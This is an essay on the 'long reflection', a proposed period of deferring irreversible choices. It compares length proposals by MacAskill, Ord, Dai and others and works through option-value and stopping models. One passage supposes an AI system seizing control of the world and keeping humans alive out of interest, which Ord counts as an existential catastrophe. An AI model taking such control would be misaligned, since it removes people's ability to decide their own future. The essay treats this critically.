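# How Long a Civilization's Long Reflection Should Last

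## What a long reflection is and what its length measures

A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible large-scale choices while it works out what is of value. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill described it in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). In his version, people would first cut the risk of extinction to "basically zero". Then perhaps 10 billion of them would spend 10,000 years working out what is worth pursuing, and nobody would move to the stars in the meantime. Ord took up the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as the second phase of a three-phase strategy. *What is existential security*, a summary of that part of the book, lists the phases as reaching safety, reflecting, and then achieving humanity's potential.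 Other proposals for the length range from months to a million years.

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford listed two open questions about the idea in its *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, namely whether humanity is likely to find itself in a situation that warrants a long reflection and, if so, how to implement one. More recently, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treated the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his word for a society on track to reach a near-best future, whatever that proves to be.

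The case for waiting starts from past moral errors. As MacAskill pointed out to 80,000 Hours, Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still believed slavery was justified. People alive now probably hold some views that are just as bad, without knowing which. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that settlers who had left Earth a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, and those who had left sixty years ago would have taken segregation.

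Subtler mistakes could be as bad. The same essay compares two theories of how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view counts only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold, so a life just under the threshold makes the world worse. If settlers fill a galaxy with a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 1, totalists would value the result at plus one trillion. But if the critical-level view is right and the threshold is 2, the result is worth minus one trillion, and the settlers would have done better to leave the galaxy empty.

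### Existential risk, existential security, lock-in and option value

Existential risk is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Whether an event qualifies doesn't depend only on how many people it kills. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord recalled that the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing even a regional collapse of civilization. An AI system that took control of the world might kill far fewer, perhaps keeping people alive because they interested it. Ord would still count that as an existential catastrophe, since people would no longer decide their own future.

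Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second condition matters a great deal, as an illustration from Ord in *What is existential security* shows. If people get the risk down to 1 percent per century and hold it there, they can expect about 100 centuries before disaster. If they instead cut the risk by a tenth each century (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on), the risks of all future centuries sum to only 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is a little over 90 percent. A constant risk can also be good enough if it is tiny. One in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years. Humanity has about a 37 percent chance of reaching the end of a 10,000-year reflection if the risk stays at 1 percent per century, and about a 90 percent chance if it starts there and falls by a tenth each century.

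Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer change the existing values, rulers or institutions. The slaveholding settlers reached it once their descendants held thousands of star systems, years of travel apart, because a reformer on Earth could then do nothing about them. Lock-in can also happen on a single planet, if a world government has a constitution that no one can amend and an automated police force that no one can turn against it.

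Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. MacAskill's example in Forethought's essay is a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can tell that a good education will keep the possibilities open. If two rival plans for using a galaxy each have an even chance of being the right one, and the right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, then choosing today is worth 50 on average. If waiting would reveal the right plan, it is worth 100 minus whatever is lost by waiting, so waiting is better as long as that loss is below 50.

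That calculation assumes that whoever holds the option later will use it well. The Global Priorities Institute describes the risk in economists' terms: a planner who defers to later generations gains their better information, but their values may have drifted from the planner's. The researcher Lukas Gloor makes a related point in a 2018 essay, excerpted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He argues that if careful and modest people control the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. In most of the bad cases, events become irreversible and such people never get to choose. Gloor still gives option value some weight. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a long reflection is worth having only if the people in it can keep control for as long as it lasts.

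### What people would put off and what would go on

During a long reflection, people would hold off on acts that nobody could undo. Settling other star systems is the standard example, used by both MacAskill and the Global Priorities Institute. The same ban should cover self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from the material they find and send those copies onward. A small group could launch one, and once it had a head start at high speed, nobody could recall it or catch it.

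A long reflection also rules out permanent constitutions, because they would fix on Earth what the reflection is supposed to leave open. MacAskill wanted even the method to stay open, so that people would not commit in advance to one way of doing moral philosophy.

Another case is the transfer of power to AI systems that people cannot correct. In a second interview from 2018, which MichaelA also reproduces, MacAskill imagined a world in which obedient AI systems run the economy and people simply tell them to find out what is right and do it. MacAskill called this "quite a reckless thing to do", despite having some sympathy for the view that moral questions have correct answers. MacAskill's alternative was for AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept making the judgements themselves or handed that role over gradually, over a very long time.

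Most of life would carry on during a long reflection. Science would continue because better knowledge of the world helps on nearly any moral view, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that greater empathy and more cooperation do too. Ordinary politics would also continue, with laws that a later parliament can repeal. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill goes further and calls for active social experiment. In passages quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks 2022), he says that societies should become more diverse if possible, and that fairly free migration between them would give some evidence of which ones are better to live in. He would also stop any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting each country's population. Larks notes that such a limit could block the migration meant to supply the evidence.

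It is unclear whether a long reflection would allow economic growth. Larks finds no outright ban on it in MacAskill's book, but a civilization confined to one solar system must run short of resources at some point. Larks also argues that growth should continue because commerce and engineering reward people who are right about the world, and the habits of thought they train are useful in moral philosophy. Without that pressure, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because their adherents shame doubters. Larks concludes that reflection should run alongside both growth and intergalactic colonization. This is a fair argument for allowing growth, but a much weaker one for colonization, which would use up the options that the reflection exists to protect.

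The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could draw the line between reversible and irreversible acts. In a passage quoted in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), he observes that many small local choices move together, and that within a few decades they add up to changes people could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take global coordination far more intrusive than the kind needed to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. This objection looks decisive against a ban on all irreversible change. It has less force against a ban on a short list of named acts, such as launches out of the solar system, that lets customs and technology drift as usual. The narrower ban would allow some permanent changes but would be easier to maintain for a long time, so the breadth of the ban and the length of the reflection are not independent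 choices.

### Clock time, subjective time and deliberative labour

"Ten thousand years" of reflection can mean three quantities. Clock time is the number of calendar years that pass in the outside world. Subjective time is how long the reflection lasts as the deliberating minds experience it, which may be longer or shorter than the clock time. Deliberative labour is the total thinking done, in person-years or their equivalent.

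For people as they are now, clock time and subjective time coincide, and labour is the number of people multiplied by the years. MacAskill's 10 billion people over 10,000 years supply 10^14 person-years if everyone takes part the whole time, or 10^12 if one person in a hundred does. An equal number of minds running 1,000 times faster, for instance in software, would live through 10,000 subjective years in ten calendar years and do the same amount of thinking. A third arrangement reaches the same total with more minds and no speed-up.

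| Who deliberates | Clock time | Subjective time | Deliberative labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at ordinary speed | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 10^14 person-years |
| 10 billion minds at 1,000 times the speed | 10 years | 10,000 years | 10^14 person-years |
| 10 trillion minds at ordinary speed | 10 years | 10 years | 10^14 person-years |

Which measure matters depends on what one wants to know. The physical resources lost by waiting depend on clock time, because stars burn their fuel at the same rate however fast anyone thinks. Boredom and impatience presumably follow subjective time. The right measure for moral progress is less obvious. Labour would be the natural one if ethics were like a search that many workers can divide among themselves. But arguments and replies have to follow one another, and ten trillion minds with ten years each may not get far along that sequence.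 *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that moral progress seems to come largely from ideas passing gradually through a network of people with different blind spots, who correct one another. If so, a large total of thinking hours could overstate how much reflection had taken place. Whether AI could shorten the calendar period depends largely on which measure tracks moral progress.

### Where the period starts and how it ends

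The usual starting point for measuring a long reflection is existential security, when humanity is safe enough to take its time. Before then, each year of waiting carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe, and people need to deal with the dangers first. Moral philosophy began earlier, but those years don't count toward the reflection's length.

Nobody will be able to observe that date directly, because "stays low" is a prediction about the future. The reference entry *Long reflection* reports a deeper objection from Hanson and another critic, Felix Stocker. They argue that getting existential risk close to zero will almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to leave for the reflection. If they are right, the two phases overlap, and some matters will be settled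 before the count begins. Existential security remains the most usable starting point, but anyone who proposes starting there should state which irreversible steps they assume people have already taken.

A long reflection can end in one of three ways. Under a fixed term, people set the length in advance. An open-ended period lasts until it meets some test, such as broad agreement on what is of value. A renewable term is a short fixed term that participants can extend repeatedly. None of these has to end in consensus. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill acknowledged that some fundamental disagreements may never go away. He said people could then compromise by devoting part of civilization to art and flourishing as common sense understands them, and other parts to pure bliss.

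### What the right length depends on

The best length depends on three things. One is the learning rate, which is the share of the remaining correctable moral error that a year of reflection removes. At 1 percent a year, reflection would remove nine-tenths of the correctable error in about 230 years. At 0.1 percent, it would take about 2,300 years, so a tenfold uncertainty in the learning rate becomes a tenfold uncertainty in the length.

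But each year of waiting also loses some of the future's value and puts the rest at risk. The annual loss from delay is the share of the future's achievable value that steadily disappears with each year people postpone using it, even if all goes well. The annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe or a bad lock-in ends the reflection in a given year, which would lose nearly everything at once.

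The remaining quantity is how long the participants will put up with the reflection. With lifespans like today's, 10,000 years is more than 300 generations, and all but the first few would live under restrictions that no one they had ever met had agreed to. Even if most of them accepted this, a ban on self-replicating probes would fail the first time anyone with the means to launch one did so.

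## The lengths that have been proposed and the reasons given

Between 2018 and 2022, three people and one institute gave a length for the long reflection. MacAskill did so three times: in his January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, eight months later in Perry's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), and in his book *What We Owe the Future*. The other figures come from the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda* (2019), computer engineer Wei Dai's post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), and Ord's *The Precipice*.

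| Date | Who | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | MacAskill, to 80,000 Hours | 10,000 years, or "tens of thousands" | Humanity may last for billions of years |
| September 2018 | MacAskill, to Perry | "Perhaps" a million years | Stars will burn for about 100 trillion years |
| February 2019 | Global Priorities Institute | "Perhaps tens of thousands of years" | None of its own; it cites MacAskill |
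| February 2019 | Dai | "Thousands or millions of years" | Philosophical problems are hard |
| 2020 | Ord, *The Precipice* | "Centuries (or more)" | Large intellectual projects, such as the Renaissance, take centuries |
| 2022 | MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | Many centuries | Civilization may last a very long time |

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 that rely on AI to do much of the thinking give far shorter periods. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests "a few years", and others suggest months or weeks.

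### MacAskill's three figures

MacAskill's reason for 10,000 years was that the question is very important and that 10,000 years is short compared with the billions of years humanity may have. He then compared civilization to a person choosing a career, and asked how long that person should reflect before committing to one. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, answered "at least a few minutes", and then "at least .1% of the whole time". MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that for a civilization with such a long future, the equivalent of those few minutes is tens of thousands of years.

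Wiblin was probably joking, but his two answers imply very different lengths. Five minutes is about one part in 8 million of an 80-year life, while 0.1 percent of that life is 29 days. If the future lasts a billion years, the first proportion gives a reflection of about 120 years and the second gives a million years. Five minutes would match a 10,000-year reflection only if the future lasted about 84 billion years. The career comparison therefore can't determine a length, because the result depends on how careful the imagined person is and how long the future lasts.

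By September the figure had grown a hundredfold. MacAskill told Perry that there was plenty of time and that the reflection might last "a million years or something". Perry asked whether "astronomical waste", the value lost while stars burn unused, should limit the wait. MacAskill said it did inform his view, and estimated from memory that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left and the stars about 100 trillion. He thought a million years was "very little time indeed" compared with those spans. He also joked that a philosopher would naturally suggest a million years of philosophy, and he thought it very unlikely that events would go this way. He put the most emphasis on people being able to take as long as they need.

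MacAskill gave Perry another reason for patience. He thinks the best possible future is astronomically better than a merely very good one, and that small differences between moral theories could lead to very different ideal futures. His example was two forms of utilitarianism, one that aims to satisfy people's preferences and one that aims to give them good experiences. Today they recommend much the same things, because people generally want what makes their lives feel better. Without technological limits, the ideal arrangement of the universe might be quite different under each. If he is right, a reflection that only rules out gross errors such as slavery would still miss most of the available value. This seems a better reason for a long reflection than the size of the future, though it doesn't give a specific length either.

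In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill lowered the proposed length to many centuries. He still argued from the premise that civilization may last a very long time. The three lengths proposed from that premise over four years differ by a factor of about a thousand.

### How good an answer has to be

The proposals also differ in what the reflection is meant to achieve. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai listed ways humanity might avoid building philosophical mistakes into AI. In one, everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonization. Humans, perhaps with help from AI systems, then spend "thousands or millions of years" solving philosophical problems. This figure is part of the scenario, not an estimate.

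A reader, William_S, questioned whether it would take so long. He wrote that philosophy good enough for "a pretty good future" might be fairly easy, even if an optimal future is very hard or impossible to work out. Dai granted a significant chance that people would get lucky in this way, but didn't want to rely on it. He thought it unlikely that anyone would need billions of years and "fairly likely" that they would need at least a hundred. He also said that a hundred years did not seem very different from thousands or millions "from a strategic perspective". That is plausible for the politics of starting such a pause, since even a century would need an agreement that outlasts everyone who signed it, but the dangers of continuing a pause differ enormously between those lengths.

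In passages from *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord says the ultimate aim is to settle which kind of future is best, but that people need not finish before they act. They need enough confidence in the "broad shape" of their goal before each step that might be irreversible. His guess of centuries or more applies to major irreversible changes in general. He thinks people could take even longer before settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. On this view, the right length depends on the step, with larger and more permanent steps requiring more thought.

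Ord's model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries across many fields while ordinary life went on. It is reasonable evidence that a deep change in thought can take that long, but it only weakly suggests that centuries would be enough for ethics. The scholars and artists of the Renaissance weren't trying to agree on what is of value, and most people alive at the time took no part. People also didn't hold back from irreversible acts in the meantime. European states, for example, conquered much of the Americas in the same period.

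Ord said in a 2020 interview, which MichaelA's page also excerpts, that he wanted a consensus of the kind "you expect people in a thousand years to agree with". This standard concerns the quality of the consensus and does not imply that the reflection should last a thousand years. It is hard to apply because those people do not exist yet. MichaelA guessed that humanity should, or at least will, spend under 10,000 years on the reflection.

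According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that he did not intend a very exact proposal, though he still wants something close to it. This is second-hand, but it fits the wording of his book, where he calls the length unclear and introduces his figure with "my guess".

### The proportion argument

MacAskill's figures all rest on the idea that even a very long delay is tiny compared with the future. If that future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten thousand years is equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life, and a delay of a million years to about 29 days. Few people would regret spending a day, or even a month, on a decision that settled the rest of their lives.

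The comparison depends on how long the future is. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives several possibilities. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has a little over 200,000 years to go. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and the last ordinary stars will form trillions of years from now. For each of these futures, the table converts three lengths of reflection into the equivalent share of an 80-year life.

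| Length of reflection | Future of 200,000 years | Future of a billion years | Future of a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 73 days | 21 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 10,000 years | 4 years | 7 hours | 25 seconds |
| 1 million years | Longer than the whole life | 29 days | 42 minutes |

The sun allows humanity a billion years, but the argument depends on how long humanity can expect to survive, which depends on existential risk. The 200,000-year column may look too low, because a long reflection starts from existential security, and a secure humanity should outlast a typical mammal species. That holds only if the risk has fallen. If it stays at 1 percent per century, as in Ord's illustration, a 10,000-year reflection would be as long as the expected future.

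If the future is that long, the argument makes a strong case for some delay over none. If there are *T* usable years of equal value and a reflection uses up the first *D* of them, it must raise the value of the remaining years by a proportion greater than *D*/(*T* − *D*) to produce a net gain. With a billion years to come, a 10,000-year reflection needs an improvement of only 0.001 percent, and a million-year reflection needs one of 0.1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance that 10,000 years of thought would double the value of the future gives an expected gain about a thousand times the value lost to the delay. Physics may change how much value is lost with each year of delay, but the margin is large.

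It doesn't show that a longer delay is better than a shorter one, which would require the extra years to gain more than they lose. At a learning rate of 0.1 percent a year, 10,000 years of reflection would leave only about 0.0045 percent of the correctable moral error. Extending the reflection to a million years could correct at most that remainder but would use up a further 0.1 percent of a billion-year future, over 20 times as much as it could gain.

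A million years makes sense only if people learn extremely slowly. At a learning rate of one part in a million per year, 10,000 years would remove about 1 percent of the correctable error, while a million years would remove about 63 percent. The annual risk of disaster would have to be even lower than that rate, because a risk of one in a million per year also adds up to a 63 percent chance of disaster over a million years. Over 10,000 years it adds up to 1 percent, which is a thousand times the 0.001 percent lost to the delay. Only the risk added by waiting should count against the reflection, since some would remain even if people went to the stars at once. Still, risk could easily matter far more than lost time, and the comparison with a human life leaves it out.

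### Whether more time would teach anything

Even a delay that sacrifices little is a waste if people learn nothing from it. Whether they would learn depends partly on what morality is, and MacAskill told Perry that he was about 50/50 on whether any moral claims are true. If none are, there is nothing to discover, but nothing is lost by waiting either, so he sets that possibility aside when deciding what to do. If there is a correct view, he hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, though he didn't expect certainty even at the end. If they failed to converge, he would become more doubtful that a correct view exists.

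More time could also make things worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous, because if today's values owe a lot to luck, a thousand years might undo gains such as the abolition of slavery. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on culture and what people believe.

A random walk would not undo the gains on average. The expected position after 1,000 years would be the same as today's, with a much wider spread around it. Patel's worry holds only if something pulls values back toward a worse average. Either way, the extra centuries would bring no expected improvement, so even a tiny loss from waiting would be too much. MacAskill's reply answers this only if the forces he has in mind tend to favour better views. He had been more cautious with Perry, saying that moral forces have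 some influence on history but probably not the largest, and that randomness explains a huge amount of it. That doesn't refute the case for a long reflection, but it means that making the period long would not be enough. People would also have to arrange it so that good arguments win more often than they have in the past.

A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people who think for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to go badly wrong, because every step of reasoning may contain a mistake. If each step is 99 percent reliable, a chain of 100 steps is sound only about 37 percent of the time. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that ethics offers no empirical feedback, which makes deep errors easy to make.

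He did suggest one partial check in that interview, judging moral theories by how their boldest claims look to later generations. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued that women should be educated and allowed to vote, and Bentham saw nothing wrong with homosexuality. Immanuel Kant held that women had no place in civil society. MacAskill counts this record in favour of utilitarianism, though he admits that the sample is small and that Bentham and Mill were wrong about colonialism. The check is also partly circular, since later generations may approve of a theory because it shaped them. If it works at all, each trial takes perhaps a century or two. That would be a better reason than the proportion argument to measure a reflection in centuries, but MacAskill did not use it to set a length.

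### How firm the figures are

The reference entry *Long reflection* lists four of the figures, each with its own citation. Hanson (2021) quotes the list in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, which attacks the proposal. The four figures are connected, though the list makes them look like separate estimates. The million-year figure is MacAskill's own. The Global Priorities Institute cites MacAskill's interview as an informal source, and he was helping to set up the institute when he gave it. Dai thought he had taken his figure from the same interview, though he wasn't sure who had suggested it first. MacAskill's remarks on the subject in that interview go no higher than tens of thousands of years, so the "millions" must have come from somewhere else, possibly the interview with Perry.

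Ord's guess is the most independent of the four, but he and MacAskill were writing a book on moral uncertainty together in 2018. Agreement among these sources is therefore weak evidence for any particular length. The institute's agenda also cites a 2018 piece by Greg Lewis, "The not-so-Long Reflection?", which was still an unpublished draft in 2019, according to a comment on MichaelA's page. Judging by the title, Lewis thought early on that the period could be shorter.

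None of the six figures was derived from a model. MacAskill gave two of them as illustrations in conversation, and neither he nor Ord supported a figure with an estimate of the learning rate or the annual hazard. The Global Priorities Institute had listed the idea only as an open question. It closed at the end of July 2025 and describes its agendas as a guide to areas that still need much more research.

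It is also unclear whose thinking the years measure. MacAskill assumed the 10,000 years would come with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and far more advanced technology. The institute allowed for improved cognitive ability, and Dai for help from AI systems. *For A Deep Reflection*, by contrast, compares a few years of AI-assisted work with 1,000 years of work by humans. Dividing MacAskill's figure by the speed of future AI would therefore be a mistake, because he had already assumed much better minds.

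## Models of when to stop deliberating

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to make irreversible decisions, usually about land and factories. Their main result is that waiting is worthwhile only if it may bring information that would change the decision. The same condition applies to a long reflection. A formula for the best length also includes how fast a civilization learns and how much it loses each year by waiting, but nobody knows the right values to use.

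### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), argued that if an activity might do lasting damage to the environment, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires an uncertain future, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking it.

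Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land now, and can choose again later if it is still undeveloped. Development is permanent. Before the later choice, the planner finds out what the land would be worth preserved (*P*) and developed (*D*). Someone who developed it at the start has to accept *D*, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who preserved it can take the better of the two, which is worth E[max(*P*, *D*)], where E is the average over everything the planner might find out. A planner who overlooks the chance to learn will credit preservation with only max(E[*P*], E[*D*]), the value of whichever use looks better today. Option value is the difference:

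option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of learning before choosing is never negative, because choosing with the facts is at least as good on average as choosing without them. It is zero if the planner would make the same choice whatever they learned. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored the chance to learn.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through a factory example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994). A firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for 200 today, and next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 600 on average. Waiting a year is worth 773, because the firm will then build only if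 the price has gone up. If the firm waited and still didn't know the price, the project would be worth only 545. Learning the price is therefore worth about 227 to a firm that is going to wait anyway, but only 173 after subtracting the loss from delay. Fisher argued in 1997 that the environmental and investment versions of option value were equivalent, but he later conceded that they are equal only in special cases. In this example the environmental version gives 227 and the investment version 173. The smaller figure is the better guide for a long reflection, because waiting causes losses there too.

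If the price could only fall to 180 or rise to 220, the firm would want the factory either way, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the news and should build at once. A long reflection would be just as pointless if people were going to use the galaxies in the same way whatever they concluded.

### The value of moral information

MacAskill and Ord, writing with the philosopher Krister Bykvist, applied this reasoning to ethics in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). By moral information they mean anything that ought to change how strongly someone believes a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Suppose a person divides their belief among several moral theories, T₁, T₂ and so on, and each theory scores every available act *A* for how much reason there is to do it. The book calls this score choice-worthiness, or CW. An inquiry could have several results, I₁,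 I₂ and so on. Its expected value is

V = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × max over A of [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(A)] − max over A of [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)]

C is credence, or degree of belief, and C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ after result Iⱼ. The part before the minus sign measures how well the person can expect to act after the inquiry, and the part after it measures how well they can expect to act without the inquiry. This is the option-value formula with moral theories in place of facts about land. It assumes someone who reasons perfectly and always does what they judge best, which is a lot to expect of a civilization over several centuries.

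In the book's main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Spending it on malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on campaigns against cages for laying hens would move 380 million hens out of cages for a year each. The head is 99 percent sure that this does no moral good, but has a 1 percent credence that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years, so their expected value is 38,000 years, less than that of the nets. Learning the truth has a 1 percent chance of changing the decision, and the change would gain 3.7 million years. The information is worth 37,000 years of healthy life, or $3.7 million at the price of nets. If the budget were fixed at $10 million, the head should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million on finding out how to use the rest.

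Another example measures the value of moral information in time. A student is choosing between charity work abroad and a career in law that would support her family. She is 95 percent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times more than equal benefits to strangers, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they matter equally. She should be willing to give up a little over 16 years of a 40-year working life to learn which view is right. That is a far larger share than the 0.1 percent Wiblin suggested to MacAskill for choosing a career.

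Both examples use invented credences and assume that the inquiries deliver certainty. The 16 years are the most that a perfect answer would be worth, and the book warns against reading them as a recommended length of study. The student might learn most of what she needs in a few years, after which more study could take more time than it was worth. How long to reflect therefore depends on how fast the answers come as well as on what they are worth.

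### A simple stopping model

The model below is an illustration rather than a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let *A* be the share of the future's achievable value that people would get by acting now, and *B* the most that reflection could add. They learn at rate λ, so after *T* years they have gained *B*(1 − e^(−λT)). Waiting costs them a share *k* of the future each year, which is the annual hazard plus the cost of delay. The value of stopping after *T* years is then

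W(T) = e^(−kT) × [A + B(1 − e^(−λT))]

The part in square brackets grows as people learn, and the factor in front shrinks as they wait. *W* is highest when the two effects balance:

λB e^(−λT) = k × [A + B(1 − e^(−λT))]

The left side is what a further year of thought would add, and the right side is what a further year of waiting would cost. Solving for *T* gives the best length:

T* = (1/λ) × ln[B(λ + k) / (k(A + B))]

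If *k* is at least λ*B*/*A*, even the first year costs more than it adds, and people should act at once.

Suppose acting now would secure 20 percent of the achievable value and reflection could add the other 80 percent. Let the learning rate be 1 percent a year and *k* be 0.01 percent a year, which is about the 1 percent per century in Ord's illustration of existential risk. The best length is then about 440 years, when a little over 1 percent of the correctable error is left. Another year of reflection would remove a hundredth of that error, adding about 0.01 percent of the achievable value, which is about the same as the expected loss from waiting. Stopping at 440 years secures about 95 percent of the achievable value on average, compared with 20 percent for acting at once.

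The table gives the best length in years for other values of λ and *k*, with *A* and *B* unchanged.

| Learning rate per year | *k* = 0.1% a year | *k* = 0.01% a year | *k* = 0.0001% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 67 | 110 |
| 1% | 220 | 440 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 470 | 2,200 | 6,700 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 4,700 | 44,000 |

If people learn at 1 percent a year, cutting *k* from 0.01 percent to 0.0001 percent only doubles the best length, from about 440 years to about 900. Each tenfold cut adds roughly 230 years, the time people need to remove nine-tenths of the remaining error. Changing the learning rate has a much larger effect. With *k* at 0.01 percent, the best length is about 67 years if people learn at 10 percent a year and about 2,200 if they learn at 0.1 percent. The best length therefore depends strongly on the learning rate and only logarithmically on risk, provided that people learn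 much faster than the losses from waiting build up.

In the bottom row, where the learning rate is 0.01 percent, the best length ranges from no reflection at all to 44,000 years, depending on *k*. Risk also limits the best length to 1/*k* years, however slowly people learn and however much they have to gain, because *B*/(*A* + *B*) is at most 1 and ln(1 + *x*) is never more than *x*. With *A* at 0.2, the limit is a little under half of 1/*k*. For MacAskill's 10,000 years to be the best length, *k* would then have to be less than about half a percent per century.

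Stopping somewhat too late is better than stopping somewhat too early. In the 440-year case, stopping after 100 years would secure 70 percent of the achievable value, while stopping after 1,000 years would secure 90 percent. Stopping after 10,000 years would secure 37 percent, which is still better than acting at once. This should partly reassure anyone who suspects that MacAskill's figure is too high, but it assumes that people can hold the hazard at 1 percent per century throughout.

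### Testing the assumptions

The best length is less sensitive to *A* and *B* than one might expect. If people could already secure 80 percent of the achievable value, it would fall from 440 years to about 300. It becomes very short only when reflection can add almost nothing. If reflection could add just 1 percent of the achievable value, the best length would be about a year.

A more serious problem is that *A* and *B* must be measured on a single scale of value that all the rival moral theories share. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example of how hard such a scale is to find. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Someone who comes to think that the two count equally could raise the value of animal welfare to the human level, or lower the value of human welfare to the animal level. The first change implies that far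 more is at stake than ordinary morality recognizes, and the second that far less is. The book treats both ways of comparing the theories as permissible, and leaves it largely to moral theory to settle how much credence each deserves.

The choice can greatly change the value of moral information. In the foundation example, the head assumes that a year of healthy human life is worth the same on both views about hens. If it were worth only a hundredth as much on the view that hens matter, the information would be worth about $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. For a long reflection, *B* therefore depends partly on moral questions that the reflection is supposed to answer, so people could only guess at *B* when they began.

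The formula also assumes that learning is smooth, but moral insight may come in jumps. Suppose one breakthrough would settle everything and has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year. This changes nothing for a fixed term, because the chance that the breakthrough has arrived by year *T* is 1 − e^(−λT), so the average value is the same as before. But people who recognised the breakthrough could stop as soon as it came. They would wait about 100 years on average and secure 99 percent of the achievable value, compared with 95 percent for a fixed 440 years. If they began with even odds that any breakthrough was possible, they should give up after about 600 years without one, when the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 1 in 400. Both strategies depend on telling a real breakthrough from a false one, which is difficult when no experiment can check it.

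Learning may also go backwards. Suppose reflection moves people either toward the best future or toward a worthless one, at the same speed, and they can't tell which. Ignoring the small loss from waiting, reflection is worth starting only if the chance of moving the right way is greater than *A*. That chance must be above 20 percent if acting now would secure 20 percent of the achievable value, and above 80 percent if acting now would secure 80 percent. Patel's worry that a thousand years might undo past moral gains is therefore a much stronger objection for people who think humanity could already do well than for those who agree with MacAskill that a merely good future falls far short of the best one.

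### An unknown learning rate

The most important number in the formula, λ, is among the hardest to estimate. The history of moral change may narrow its range, but people would probably have to begin deliberating without knowing it to within a factor of ten.

Suppose they think they are equally likely to learn at 10 percent a year or at 0.1 percent, with *k* at 0.01 percent and *A* and *B* as before. Putting the average rate of about 5 percent into the formula gives a term of about 120 years, which is much too short if learning turns out to be slow. The best fixed term is about 1,480 years, which secures 78 percent of the achievable value on average.

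A civilization can do better by leaving the end date open. If it finds out within the first 67 years how fast it is learning, it can stop at 67 years if learning is fast and continue to about 2,200 years if learning is slow, which raises the average to 86 percent. It loses nothing by leaving the date open during those first 67 years, because it would want to reflect for at least that long in either case.

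The two cases would be hard to tell apart. Fast learners would have corrected nearly all their errors after 67 years, so their views would have stopped changing. But views also stop changing when people are afraid to disagree, or when everyone has learned the same mistaken doctrine at school. Waiting for opinion to settle is therefore a safe test only if people are free to dissent and some are trying to.

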